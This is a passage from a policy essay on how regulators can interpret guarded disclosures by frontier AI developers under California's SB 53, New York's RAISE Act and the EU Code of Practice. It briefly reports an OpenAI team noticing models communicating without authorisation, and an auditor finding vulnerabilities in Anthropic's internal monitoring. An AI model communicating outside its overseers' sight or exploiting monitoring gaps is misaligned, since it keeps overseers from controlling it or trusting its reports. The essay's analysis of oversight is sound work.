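SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write those frameworks vaguely. The first dispute was about vague wording. In February the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread a passage, which the company itself called "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined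 high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability.

The second dispute was about risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific regulatory obligations. The contents page lists risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained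 the foundation of its approach.

The absence of risk tiers is informative only because a law or framework had mentioned them. It is good evidence that OpenAI either didn't follow its own document or interprets it differently from the Midas Project, but weak evidence that OpenAI was privately alarmed about loss of control. All four fields were blank, including cyber offence, where the company had openly given Astra its highest rating. One ordinary cause, such as continuing to use the older framework's format, would explain all the blanks. The omission would have been much more suspicious if OpenAI had left out only loss of control and filled in the other three.

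The missing loss-of-control tier still matters most to readers, because the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess that risk at all. The state can ask OpenAI for the missing tier.

A small change to Verrecchia's model shows how a penalty alters the meaning of silence. As before, a speaker's news is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosing it costs c. Now silence costs a fine f. A speaker at the threshold t is indifferent when

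t − c = t/2 − f, which gives t = 2(c − f).

If the disclosure cost c is 0.3 and there is no fine, everyone with news below 0.6 stays silent, and listeners value silence at 0.3. A fine of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.2, so listeners should value silence at only 0.1. If the fine is at least as large as c, unravelling is complete. A fine of 0.01 lowers the threshold only to 0.58, so listeners should value silence almost as they would with no fine.

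California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably closer to the last case. Anthropic's annualized revenue in August was more than $65 billion, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. Bad publicity and the company's relations with other regulators may matter more. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and there seems to have been no public enforcement action under the law by early December 2026.

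The duty to assess catastrophic risk also changes what overseers can infer from silence. In Dye's model, speakers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for speakers with no news. A developer that must assess each new model can't credibly claim to have nothing to report, unless it made the assessment so superficial that it learned little.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have breached it yet. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that registration for large developers opened on 10 November, and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week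 later.

The act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rules as California's on redactions and misleading statements but differs in details that affect guarded statements. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, which leaves less room for vagueness. It can set its own schedule for reporting on internal use only if the state agrees. It must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by declining to reach a conclusion.

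Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to this chapter that develop the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each one, while the public may get only a summary without the sensitive parts. The full report may cover what the summary leaves out, so a gap in the summary is weak evidence of concealment. A gap in the full report is more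 serious, and the Commission can respond by requesting documents. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice and AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Code voluntary; legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
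| Information on internal use | Confidential summaries on a schedule the developer may set | Confidential summaries on a schedule the state must accept | Part of the model report to the AI Office |
| Protection for staff who report risks | Employees who work on the most serious risks | None in the act itself | A promise in the code not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

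For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum European fine would be nearly $2 billion. If developers expect the Commission to use its powers, a blank field could therefore be much stronger evidence in a report to the AI Office than in one to California.

### Four ways of finding out more

A regulator could require developers to publish more. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally, and they propose a list of questions. These include whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If every developer had to answer the same questions, readers could compare the answers and would notice a missing one.

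Some answers would help competitors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or relative figures, or delaying publication briefly, while giving regulators the details. They admit that companies would still risk a regulator finding their practices concerning. A developer that lets models work for days with little review would have a reason to be vague about it even in a confidential report.

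Confidential reports can contain figures that companies would never publish. In Ding's model, a confidential channel to defenders also makes rivals much less likely to accelerate after a public warning. But the public has to trust that somebody competent reads the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which could let several small offices pool their expertise. But more people would then have access, so companies might write more cautiously.

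Confidential reporting also makes public silence harder to interpret. If a developer hasn't publicly mentioned an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it concealed the incident or reported it to the state. Anonymised summaries may not help much, because there are so few large developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful could identify the company.

An outside auditor with access to the unredacted text can tell the public whether the hidden parts contradict the visible ones, without revealing what was hidden. METR has come closest to this in its two reviews that drew on material Anthropic redacted from the public versions. Someone with only the redacted versions could have counted the redactions but could not have judged whether they mattered.

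Auditors can also test things that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Close reading would not have revealed them, because Anthropic presumably didn't know about them.

At present, though, a developer usually invites the auditor and decides what to show. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, objects that required audits would depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take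 years to develop. Independent experts are scarce too. One contributor to Ziosi's report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives developers' reports.

Independent checking is also rare in published safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot in which nine of ten papers on AI alignment discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that researchers readily admit uncertainty and seldom have anyone else check their claims.

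Staff testimony is the most direct evidence of what decision-makers believed, because employees may have heard them say it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people in the company with authority to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and must generally share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

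The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover talking to reporters. Legislators removed contractors from it late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints about these changes. The OpenAI team that noticed models communicating without authorisation in May might not have qualified, depending on its members' jobs. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report violations.

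Even a protected witness offers only one person's view, as Sutskever did in his memo about Altman, and people who come forward are probably unhappier than their colleagues. An investigator should therefore also interview staff who didn't volunteer.

| Source | What it reveals best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Facts that everyone can compare across companies | Helps rivals and attackers; companies learn to write for their readers |
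| Confidential reports | Sensitive figures and incidents | The public can't check them; regulators need expert staff |
| Outside audit with unredacted text | Whether hidden evidence supports the public statement | Expensive; few independent auditors; access often depends on the developer |
| Protected staff testimony | What decision-makers said and thought | One person's view; risky for the witness |

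### Using an inference to choose what to inspect

A regulator that can't audit every company can use these inferences to choose which ones to inspect. In the earlier example of a dropped sentence, 100 of 1,000 companies privately believed their model had crossed a danger threshold, and 60 of those were among the 195 that dropped the sentence. A regulator with time for 195 inspections would find those 60 by inspecting the companies that dropped it, but would find only about 20 by choosing at random. If it fined all 195, though, it would punish 135 companies for a belief they didn't hold.

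Inspections also burden companies, and the SEC study suggests how developers might respond. If dropping the sentence reliably brought inspectors, worried companies would learn to keep it. A regulator could guard against this by dividing its inspections between the two groups. If it inspected 98 companies that dropped the sentence and 97 that kept it, it would find only about 35 of the worried ones, but a company that kept the sentence would still face a 12% chance of inspection.

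Regulators can often make better use of a suspicious passage by using it to decide what to ask, rather than which developer to single out. If one developer becomes vague about how well it monitors its internal models, the regulator can ask every developer about monitoring. That way, no company is penalized for hedging, and companies have little to gain from rewording their model cards.

If a model could do serious harm while regulators wait for better evidence, they have good reason to demand answers quickly, and perhaps to ask the developer to delay release while it replies. They would still have poor grounds for declaring that the company holds a particular belief. Some people would let regulators treat guardedness as proof, because civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, and several independent signs could raise an estimate above 50%. But such estimates depend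 on rates that nobody has measured, and a company could hardly defend itself against a guessed number.

American courts sometimes draw conclusions from silence, but under stricter conditions. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that a person's silence may count against them in a civil proceeding when they refuse to answer evidence put to them. Under federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. In both situations, the silent party knew what it was supposed to provide. A developer is in a similar position if it refuses a specific, lawful request for its unredacted text, but not if it has only written a cautious sentence.

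A regulator can also penalise a missing answer without deciding what it conceals. If California concluded that OpenAI had to publish a loss-of-control tier for Astra, it could seek a fine for the omission without having to show that anyone at OpenAI thought the tier would be high.
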